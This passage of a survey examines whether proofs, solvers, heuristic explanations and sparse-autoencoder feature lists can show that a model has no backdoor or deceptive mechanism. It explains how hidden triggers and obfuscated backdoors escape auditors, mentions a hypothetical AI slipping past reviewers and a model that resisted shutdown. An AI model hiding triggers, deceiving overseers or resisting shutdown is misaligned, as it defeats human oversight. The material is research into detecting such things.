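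The drawback is that running the model on every possible input takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the input multiplies the count of possible inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every input to a model that finds the largest of twenty numbers would take about 2<sup>70</sup> times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

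### Shortening the proof

The team worked out the mechanism in one network and confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight and outputs a weighted average of what it reads from them. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number that exceeds the others by five gets nearly 500 times the weight of each. The head then raises the scores of the numbers it has weighted most. The last number in the input also slightly affects the scores without passing through the head, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

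Each of the team's proofs has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the result of a certain calculation on the weights never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The second is that calculation, run on one network's weights. The team's account of the mechanism helped them choose a good calculation, but the argument does not assume the account is correct. If they have misunderstood a network, the bound will still be valid but too low to be useful.

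The first shortcut relies on the head computing an average. Take the input 5, 20, 12, 8. The right answer is 20, and the numbers 5 and 12 can interfere with it. Together they interfere no more than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network is right on every arrangement of 20, 8 and 5, and on every arrangement of 20, 8 and 12, with 8 always last, it is also right on the original input. The proof then needs to consider only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other. There are about 87,000 of these, with a few cases for each. Since order hardly matters, the proof assumes the worst order instead of checking every order.

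This proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the network on every input. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Most of the missing 4.6 percentage points come from inputs that the network gets right but the proof must count as wrong, because it assumes a worse case than the one that occurs.

To reduce the computation further, the team avoided looping over three numbers at once. They grouped the numbers well below the largest and gave the whole group the worst effect of any member. They also looked for the worst direct effect of the last number separately from everything else. This allows impossible combinations, in which the last number has one value in one part of the calculation and a different value in another. Astrée's intervals lose precision in the same way when a program computes *y* − *x*. The team recovered much of the lost precision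 by splitting some quantities into an average, which they could handle exactly, and a small deviation, for which they assumed the worst.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Consider three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider two at a time, with averages split off | 2 million | 70.2% |
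| Consider two at a time, without that step | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Some strategies replaced the full table of attention scores with a single pattern that depends only on a number's size. With these strategies, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fit the pattern more closely. The bound can therefore measure how good an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for that purpose. An explanation that leaves out something important will yield either a weak bound or a long proof.

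The method also works on longer inputs. The team trained another 604 networks to find the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers. For twenty, the proof that handles three numbers at a time still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average and ran in under two minutes.

### What the bound leaves open

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy limits how many errors a network makes but not where they fall. It allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, so a network could satisfy it and still have a backdoor that changes the answer on a thousand chosen inputs. To rule that out, the proof's slack would have to be smaller than the share of inputs that the backdoor affects. Of the team's proofs, only the one that runs the network on every input is that tight.

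Gross and colleagues name another obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. Each table is a simple pattern plus small leftover numbers with no apparent structure. The product is also close to a simple pattern, so the leftovers evidently do not build up. But the team could not prove this without carrying out the full multiplication, which they were trying to avoid. When they assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, they got a worthless error bound, orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

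That happened in a network with one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem will be worse in a large language model, where even the best tools leave part of the activations unexplained. They see scaling compact proofs as largely the same problem as scaling interpretability, and they describe both as open. Their networks also lacked MLPs, the layers of individual units that hold most of the weights in a typical language model. Wu and colleagues have since applied the method to small networks trained on the arithmetic of finite groups, which generalises clock arithmetic.

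### Proof by solver

In an older line of work, researchers give the network's weights and a property to a general-purpose solver without trying to understand the network. The solver either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced an influential solver, Reluplex, in 2017. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. A unit is on if its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once a solver has fixed which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to check exactly. But 300 units have up to 2<sup>300</sup> on-off combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex avoided most of them by fixing a unit as on or off only when the check required it. Checking one property still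 took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

Solvers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the thirteen competing tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. The best tools calculate bounds on each layer's outputs, much as Astrée does for program variables. If the bounds are too loose to settle the problem, the tool picks a unit, considers its on and off cases separately, and tries again.

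The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard verification is. Some of the properties for this network allow only a single pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. Their designers shrank them because transformers are hard to verify.

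A typical property is that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2/255 never changes the network's label for a given photograph. One network, trained specifically to be easy to verify, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but the leading tool could prove that the label is both correct and stable for only 66.0%. A bigger limitation for ruling out a hidden trigger is that the proof covers only images close to those someone has chosen, and the trigger may lie outside that range. A few benchmarks cover every possible input within set limits, but they involve control systems with only two to six input variables.

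Language appears in the competition in a very reduced form. One benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, into lists of 30 numbers. The solver then checks a classifier of about 4,000 weights that takes those numbers as input, so the proof does not cover the language model. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems in this benchmark, and the property was false in 662 of them.

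A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one verdict that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool gave 955 incorrect verdicts and the winner gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but there is no equally simple check when a tool reports that a property holds. One benchmark therefore includes hidden counterexamples that are hard to find, to catch tools that wrongly report that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks matter more as AI writes more of the software. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is "vibe-coded" according to its makers, meaning that they had an AI write the code. It settled 3,108 problems to the winner's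 3,164 and gave no incorrect verdicts.

### Circuits with guarantees

Solvers can also check claims about a network's internals. Researchers who think they have found a circuit usually test it by setting the rest of the network to zero, or to average values, and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then had a solver prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a region around each chosen input.

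They searched for circuits in four small vision networks, once with the usual sampling test and once with the solver. Depending on the network, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that passed the sampling test also matched the full network throughout the region. The circuits found with the solver were guaranteed to match it and were only slightly larger, but they took much longer to find. On one image dataset, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes with the solver, compared with a quarter of a second with sampling.

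Hadad and colleagues can also prove that no smaller circuit exists, which is an absence claim about a network's internals. A group of components is a blocking set if no circuit that leaves out the whole group can reproduce the network's behaviour. Every working circuit must therefore contain at least one member of each blocking set. If a search finds three blocking sets with no members in common, any working circuit needs at least three components. He et al. had to test every smaller set, but this argument can exclude many at once. It covers only the chosen input regions, and it requires that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, which Hadad and colleagues prove under certain conditions on how they test the circuit.

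*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers larger models but is less rigorous. It checks whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, keeps the same next-word prediction when the numbers representing a text shift slightly. The method estimates how far the output can move and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, a search for counterexamples found no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. However, at one size of shift, the larger factor reduced the share of cases certified from 54% to 40%. The 450 checks used only 150 distinct samples, so by the rule of three the true error rate could be as high as 2%, or higher if the search missed counterexamples. The certificates are test results with a safety margin and lack the soundness of the seL4 proof.

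### Explanations weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses the same small transformer to introduce an alternative, the heuristic explanation. Like a proof, a heuristic explanation derives a conclusion about the network's behaviour from its weights, but it may treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think they are related.

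This assumption addresses the problem of compounding errors. Suppose 100 small errors each push a result up or down by 1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the same way and the total is 100. If the errors are independent, the total is typically about 10, and a heuristic explanation can use this smaller figure.

Treating the errors as independent sacrifices soundness, since they may not be. For instance, a backdoor could consist of many effects that are each negligible but add up on one input. An explanation that treated these effects as noise would underestimate the risk. ARC hopes that a good enough explanation would include whatever makes the effects add up. But if a method looks for the explanation that best accounts for ordinary behaviour, including a mechanism that hardly ever affects that behaviour would improve the explanation very little, so the method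 could leave it out.

ARC scores an explanation by adding up surprise, measured in bits. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 1,000 coin flips that all come up heads, or 1,000 bits. If an explanation takes 100 bits to state and makes all the answers expected, the total drops to 100. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. This defines precisely when nothing is left to explain, and a claim that a network lacks a property would need such a definition if it were based on understanding the network.

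### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

One use ARC has in mind for such explanations is estimating the probability of outputs too rare to show up in testing. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who sample today's inputs would probably never see the bad behaviour, but in 2032 it would be common. Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising here than methods that only run it.

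In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared several methods for estimating how likely a transformer is to produce a particular rare word or word fragment, given inputs from a source such as English text or computer code. The transformers had one to four layers. Some of the methods search for inputs that make the output likely, then give those inputs less weight to correct for the search. If the search makes such inputs 1,000 times more common than normal, each one counts for a thousandth. Other methods fit a simple statistical distribution to the network's internal numbers and calculate how much of it falls in the range that would produce the output.

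The methods that search for inputs did better. On two of the models, their average error was between 2.2 and 3.3 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best method based on internal numbers, and 6.5 and 6.9 for always guessing the same probability. This is awkward for ARC's programme, because a method that relies on finding examples fails when it finds none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest outputs, and the estimate then drops to zero. An auditor who took that zero at face value would claim that the model never produces the output, when the search had only failed to find an example.

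The same paper reports that the method based on internal numbers tends to err in the other direction, overestimating the probability of rare outputs, because it treats quantities as independent when they are only uncorrelated and handles the extreme values common in language models badly. Overestimates lead to false alarms, which are the safer mistake for an auditor. The paper also describes reaching a rare event in stages. If one input in 100 passes a first threshold, one in 100 of those passes a second, and so on through four thresholds, the overall probability is one in 100 million, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in 100. This works if there are partial signs of the behaviour to follow, but a backdoor that responds only to an exact password might give none.

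Results from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026 show that the approach is still limited even on very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The challenge is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples, as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. Nobody can yet do this for most of the larger networks in the collection. ARC would regard success on one with 432 weights as a major breakthrough. It has reported preliminary progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers.

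The approach lost to sampling at estimating ordinary accuracy, which sampling does very well. It might still do better on rare events, where sampling is useless. But if a method cannot account for what a network of 432 weights does on typical inputs, we have little reason to trust its estimate of what a language model does on one input in a billion. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

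### Whether a hidden trigger can be detected at all

Estimates of rare outputs could fail because current methods are poor, or because someone has hidden a trigger so well that no method could find it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the second possibility as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker starts with a yes-or-no function from a known class. A random input then becomes the trigger. The attacker must choose a second function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can see the function's full description, and the attacker knows the defender's method.

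If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This measures the flexibility of the class by the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's chance of losing is at most ε times the VC dimension, up to a constant factor, so detection is nearly certain when ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

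Rarer backdoors are easier to detect. The defender draws a small sample of inputs, records the suspect function's outputs, and learns a new function from them. If the backdoor is rare, the sample probably contains no altered outputs, so the new function predicts the output of the original function. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the given input, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. When the backdoor is rarer, the defender can use larger samples without including altered outputs, which improves the predictions.

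This method can take exponential time, which makes it impractical, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, an efficient defence exists. They also construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, so the reverse does not always hold. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, given two standard cryptographic assumptions (that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist). Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every network. As with Rice's theorem, it may still be possible to inspect a particular network.

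The positive results depend on two assumptions that matter for absence claims: the trigger is random, and the defender only has to judge a specific input as it arrives. If the attacker could choose the trigger, nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one, and defence would be impossible. An auditor who claims that a model has no backdoor has to judge the model without being shown the trigger. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient auditor who lacks the trigger.

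Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates when it sees signs of being in training and stops when those signs are missing. They point out that the analogy fails on the first assumption, because nobody randomly picks the situations in which such a model would misbehave. They are also wary of defences that learn a replacement, since similar training produced the problem.

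They see more promise in defences based on how a function reaches its answer. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about its input. Singling out one rare input to treat it differently takes many questions, so a defender can raise the alarm whenever an input leads to an unusually long series. This works when all inputs are equally likely and the tree is not too large, and it takes no longer than running the tree once.

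The same idea can fail for other kinds of function. The paper describes an example from Thomas Read, in which a formula outputs 1 when the last two bits of its input are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1, so the two differ on a single input. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that almost never switches on, which an auditor could look for. But Read rewrote the formula so that every step receives every possible combination of values on at least an eighth of all inputs. An auditor looking for rarely used parts would then miss the backdoor.

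Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation but could well produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer checking its own model has access to the training data and the whole training process. They suggest this access might be enough to find a trigger hidden in the finished weights.

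## The proposal to list every feature in a model

Nobody can test every input to a language model, but it may be possible to examine every part of one. In 2022, Anthropic's interpretability researchers suggested that listing every feature in a model would be a big step towards showing that the model never does certain things. Such a claim would cover even situations that no tester had imagined, because any features active in them would be on the list. Researchers call this approach enumerative safety.

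Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the motivation for listing every feature in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Safety researchers want to be able to say that a model will never lie, but machine learning normally measures average performance on familiar inputs, and a model might lie only on an unfamiliar one. Olah hoped that researchers could enumerate a complete set of features instead of inputs. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought there was a significant chance it would not work.

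Because of superposition, features don't each have their own unit, so researchers can't list the features by listing the units. Superposition also prevents them from finding features one at a time by subtracting each feature's direction from the activations before looking for the next. The directions are not quite perpendicular, so subtracting one removes part of the others. Researchers have mainly used SAEs to produce a list despite these problems.

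### The argument in steps

The argument for enumerative safety needs four premises:

1. The list contains every feature in the model.
2. Each feature's label correctly describes when the feature is active and what it does.
3. Features that are harmless individually do not combine into something harmful.
4. No feature on the list is dangerous.

If all four premises are true, the model contains no dangerous mechanism. An auditor checks the last premise by reading the list, but this provides little evidence that the model is safe unless the other three are also true.

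The last premise is false for any capable model, because such a model represents deception. The 2022 proposal acknowledged this and suggested a narrower claim, that the model's features for deception take no part in certain circuits. To check that claim, an auditor would need to know both what the features are and how they affect one another.

### Known concepts missing from the list

One way to test whether a list of features is complete is to check it for things the model can name. Templeton and colleagues did this with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE.

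To look for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that mentioned it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five features most active on the last word or word fragment. Claude then described what each of the five responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists, *especially* Feynman, would barely count, while one for mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would not. The 60% therefore depends partly on how specific the judges required a description to be, and the method would have missed a suitable feature that ranked sixth.

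The test is still useful because it measures sensitivity on concepts known to be present. If a search for a dangerous feature were also 60% sensitive, finding nothing would lower a 10% prior probability that the feature exists only to about 4%.

Concepts that appear rarely in text were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and obscure ones usually did not. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest SAE were ever active. The chance that a concept had its own feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one in 12 million words, or roughly one divided by the number of active features. The same rule held for the two smaller SAEs. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a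 billion words takes about a billion active features.

Deception is a common topic, so an SAE of this size should have features for it, and this one does. The things an auditor most wants to rule out are more specific. A feature for deceiving operators once a particular project begins might be active on almost none of the SAE's training text, and a secret trigger phrase might never appear in it. An auditor could add text about a suspected concept so that it is no longer rare, but much of the appeal of a complete list was that it would also reveal concepts nobody suspected.

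Nobody knows how long a complete list would be. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the roughly 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3% of the total. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than was used to train the model.

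### Tests on data with known features

Checks like the one on London boroughs cover only concepts that people can name. For a stricter test, researchers build artificial activations from features they chose, train an SAE on them and count how many of the features it recovers.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, packed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active in each list. They gave every SAE exactly 3,200 features and set it to use about 20 at a time, advantages nobody has with a real model. In one version of the test, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. Three of the four types of SAE recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. All four types still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the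 activations, so a fairly good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features.

This is largely because an SAE is trained to reproduce activations accurately on average, and a feature that is almost never active has almost no effect on that average.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features, and it imitates more of the structure of real concepts. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The researchers scored each SAE feature as a detector of the true feature it matched best, using F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The probes had the advantage of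 labels, which an auditor searching for unknown features would not have.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made their SAEs too small, with 4,096 features each, because they assume that any SAE for a real language model will have fewer features than the model does. At least three quarters of the true features therefore had no SAE feature of their own, so a complete list was impossible. The SAEs also gave imperfect descriptions of the features they did find. An SAE with too few features can lower its reconstruction error by blending several true features into one.

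SAEs fall short even in SynthSAEBench, where features are exactly directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the fault lies in how SAEs are designed and trained. Defenders of SAEs sometimes offer a different explanation for poor results on real models, which is that features there may be only roughly directions. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features closer together, one SAE design reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features worse, so better reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has captured the features more accurately.

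Two experiments recovered nearly every feature, but neither used data with rare features, which an auditor is most likely to miss. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes a training algorithm that recovered nearly all of 4,096 artificial features when each sample combined three features chosen at random with equal probability. Consistent with this result, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and small experiments that SAEs generally fail to recover every feature unless very few are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues found that when all 3,200 features were equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them, although another type recovered only three features.

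Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, so they judge SAEs by indirect measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard set. At some settings, two of them gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. On artificial data, where the true features are known, one of these two also gave higher scores at some settings to SAEs that matched those features less well. The most reliable of the six uses 113 datasets, but it still distinguished poorly between similar SAEs. A developer who claimed to have listed nearly all of a model's features would therefore have no trustworthy way to prove it.

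### Whether the labels are right

Labelling even one feature properly takes several tests. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that was active when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was not active on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which suggested that it did not represent typos in general. It was active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, and on code that divides by zero. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. They concluded that the feature represents errors in code, but they suspected that other features represent other kinds of error.

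Most features get much less attention, and an AI model usually labels them from examples. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model judge how well the label matched the text in about 1,000 cases where a given feature was active. The match was very good when the feature was strongly active and worse when it was weakly active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that labelling features by their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that weak activity is less specific, but they were not very concerned, because strong activity has the most influence on what the model does.

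That objection is about false alarms, but an absence claim depends more on missed cases, where the concept is present and its feature stays inactive. Templeton and colleagues found these harder to measure, because doing so requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. They did confirm that the bridge feature responds to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. If a feature labelled "lying" is inactive throughout a conversation, that is evidence of honesty only if the feature is active on nearly all lies, and nobody has established this for any such feature.

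One reason to expect gaps in an SAE's features is that training penalises the SAE for using more of them. Suppose a model has a feature for dogs and another for golden retrievers. An accurate SAE would need both to describe a golden retriever, but it can reduce the penalty by adding the "dog" direction to its "golden retriever" feature and leaving "dog" inactive. The "dog" feature then appears to detect dogs in general but ignores golden retrievers. David Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption. Similarly, a "deception" feature could respond to every familiar kind of deception except one, because a more specific feature with a harmless-sounding label had absorbed it.

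The features on the list also depend on the size of the SAE. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes feature splitting, in which one feature in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Splitting might help an auditor, since a broad "deception" feature could divide into one for deception in fiction and one for deception by the model itself. But an auditor who reads a short list may approve a broad label without seeing the narrower features it covers.

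Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, meaning one correct set into which the activations divide. If they are right, the lists will not converge on such a set as SAEs grow. In the same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Pooling the lists from many training runs would probably add some features, but if every run favours common concepts, the pooled list will still miss rare ones, however many runs an auditor adds.

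Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real language model while holding either the feature directions or the patterns that activate them at, or close to, random values. They then measured how well an AI model could use a feature's label to predict when the feature would be active. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The rest of each partly random SAE was still trained, so its features may have tracked something real in the text. But if features with random directions can have labels almost as accurate as ordinary ones, an accurate label does not show that the language model itself uses the feature.

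### Harmless features in combination

Even if the list is complete and every label is correct, the model could still do something harmful by combining features that are harmless separately. Templeton and colleagues give a benign example, in which a model with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State can represent New York City without a feature for it. This may explain some of the missing boroughs. It also means that a complete list of features may omit things the model can represent.

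Models also compute by combining features. Amodei gives the example of a Claude model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Anthropic has traced only a small number of these circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions. The 12 million working features in the largest SAE form about 72 trillion pairs, and a circuit may involve many more than two features.

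Soares's imaginary laboratory AI planned to get past its reviewers with this kind of combination, made up entirely of ordinary problem-solving steps. An auditor reading a list of that system's features could approve every one.

Olah hopes that features are organised, so that nobody has to examine them individually. For example, some language models appear to have a family of units that each respond to a particular word in a particular language, and someone who understands the pattern understands the whole family. This would make a long list of features much easier to read, but it would help less with a harmful combination that belonged to no family.

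### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's reply

In a 2025 essay, Amodei set a goal short of a complete list. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this goal within five to ten years, but he worried that this may be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

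He wants to look inside the model because he thinks behaviour is a poor guide to deception. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but you can't rely on them.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to agree that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a public conversation in March 2025, he described the ambitious aim as assuming that a model has a true set of concepts and that the right SAE will decipher them perfectly, and called this "so hopeless". After Amodei's essay appeared, Nanda published a reply saying that people who make the usual argument for interpretability apply a double standard. They are right that behavioural tests can miss deception, but they overlook that interpretability can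 miss it too. A search that finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one, and Nanda asked whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure it had none.

Nanda and Amodei are closer than this suggests. Nanda acknowledged that Amodei's essay never explicitly says interpretability is the only reliable path, and he reframed his reply. By high reliability, Nanda meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect "most" problems, which a tool that caught 90% of them would meet. That would be a major achievement, but a null result from such a tool would not justify claiming that a problem is absent.

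They differ more on what to do next. Nanda favours using several imperfect safeguards together, because they may miss different things. He expected reading a model's written reasoning to yield progress more easily than interpretability. Some readers who welcomed his reply doubted this, and one argued that the models we most need to control may well reason in a form that people can't read.

### The ambitious and pragmatic cases

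Robert Wiblin's summary of his July 2025 interview with Nanda describes the most ambitious vision of the field as "probably dead". Nanda had moved from expecting a low chance of an enormous benefit to expecting a high chance of a moderate one. Wiblin suggested that deception could be in the 10% of a model that nobody understands, or in the last 1%. Nanda thought that no one should expect certainty from any area of safety research, and that a moderately reliable way to find deceptive models would still be extremely useful.

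The pragmatic approach is to choose a problem, try the simplest method first and use more elaborate methods only if it fails. Nanda's team applied it to a report that a model had resisted being shut down. The researchers read the model's reasoning, without needing to examine its features, and found that it seemed to be confused about its instructions. It had been told to finish some maths problems, which a shutdown would prevent. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance disappeared completely.

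That experiment explained a behaviour people had already seen. Olah's case for ambition is stronger for the harder task of ruling out behaviour nobody has seen. He argues that someone who starts with a hypothesis about a network can easily find misleading evidence for it. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect dogs' heads in an early layer of an image model. The probe may work well because the layer represents snouts, fur and eyes, even though the network has not yet combined them into a head. Olah thinks researchers can settle such questions only by working up from the smallest parts. Nanda accepts that this kind of science might matter more than his own approach, but he would find it much less promising if he thought human-level AI was more likely than not within two years.

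By 2026, researchers were still trying to repair SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard imperfect recovery as the problem new designs should solve. Korznikov and colleagues want researchers to show that every new design beats their partly random SAEs. Neither group suggests that an existing SAE comes close to listing all of a model's features.

AI could do much of the work. Nanda says he can't predict what a data centre full of expert AI researchers would achieve, and mentions that they could inspect every SAE feature in detail. This would make it practical to check labels as carefully as Templeton and colleagues checked the label on the code-error feature, but it would not add features that the SAE had missed. Olah warns that if AI audits AI, people have to trust the auditor, and that ways to avoid relying on that trust could make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

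### Running only the part that is understood

A reader of Nanda's reply suggested avoiding the problem of completeness by running only the part of a model that people understand and discarding the rest. If they understood 99.9% of the model, a deceptive circuit hidden in the other 0.1% would never run. The developer would then need to show that the understood part works well enough to be useful, but not that the discarded part is harmless.

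Another reader agreed in principle but noted that existing explanations address tiny pieces of a model and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those pieces. Nanda objected to what people currently count as understanding. Even if a model ran only on an SAE's features, the exact strength of each feature could carry information that its label leaves out, and some features might not mean what their labels suggest. A stricter definition might solve this, but he would still worry about what could emerge from a very large number of small rules that each make sense. He thought there was a more than 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could hide something in a system that people believed they understood.

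The suggestion therefore removes the need for a complete list, but the labels still have to be right and the features still have to be harmless in combination. Nanda mainly doubted whether anyone could reach 99.9%, but he thought the idea might well help if they could.

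## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

To say that people understand 90% or 99.9% of a model, someone has to measure the percentage. For SAEs, the usual measures start from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE rewrites a list of activations **x** as

**x** = **b** + *z*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + **e**

Here **b** is the constant, each **d** is a feature's direction and each *z* is its strength. The last term, **e**, is the error, the part of **x** that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which researchers call dark matter. It includes concepts that the SAE never learned, such as the missing London boroughs, and anything that a sum of a few directions can't express. An auditor could therefore inspect every feature in an SAE without examining any of its dark matter.

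### Variance unexplained and loss recovered

The fraction of variance unexplained is the average squared length of the SAE's reconstruction error, divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the mean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

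Loss recovered measures how much of the model's performance survives. A language model's loss on a token (a word or word fragment) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, in units called nats. Researchers measure the average loss three times: with the model intact, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations at one layer, and with those activations ablated, which often means set to zero. The score is

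loss recovered = (*L*<sub>ablated</sub> − *L*<sub>SAE</sub>) / (*L*<sub>ablated</sub> − *L*<sub>original</sub>)

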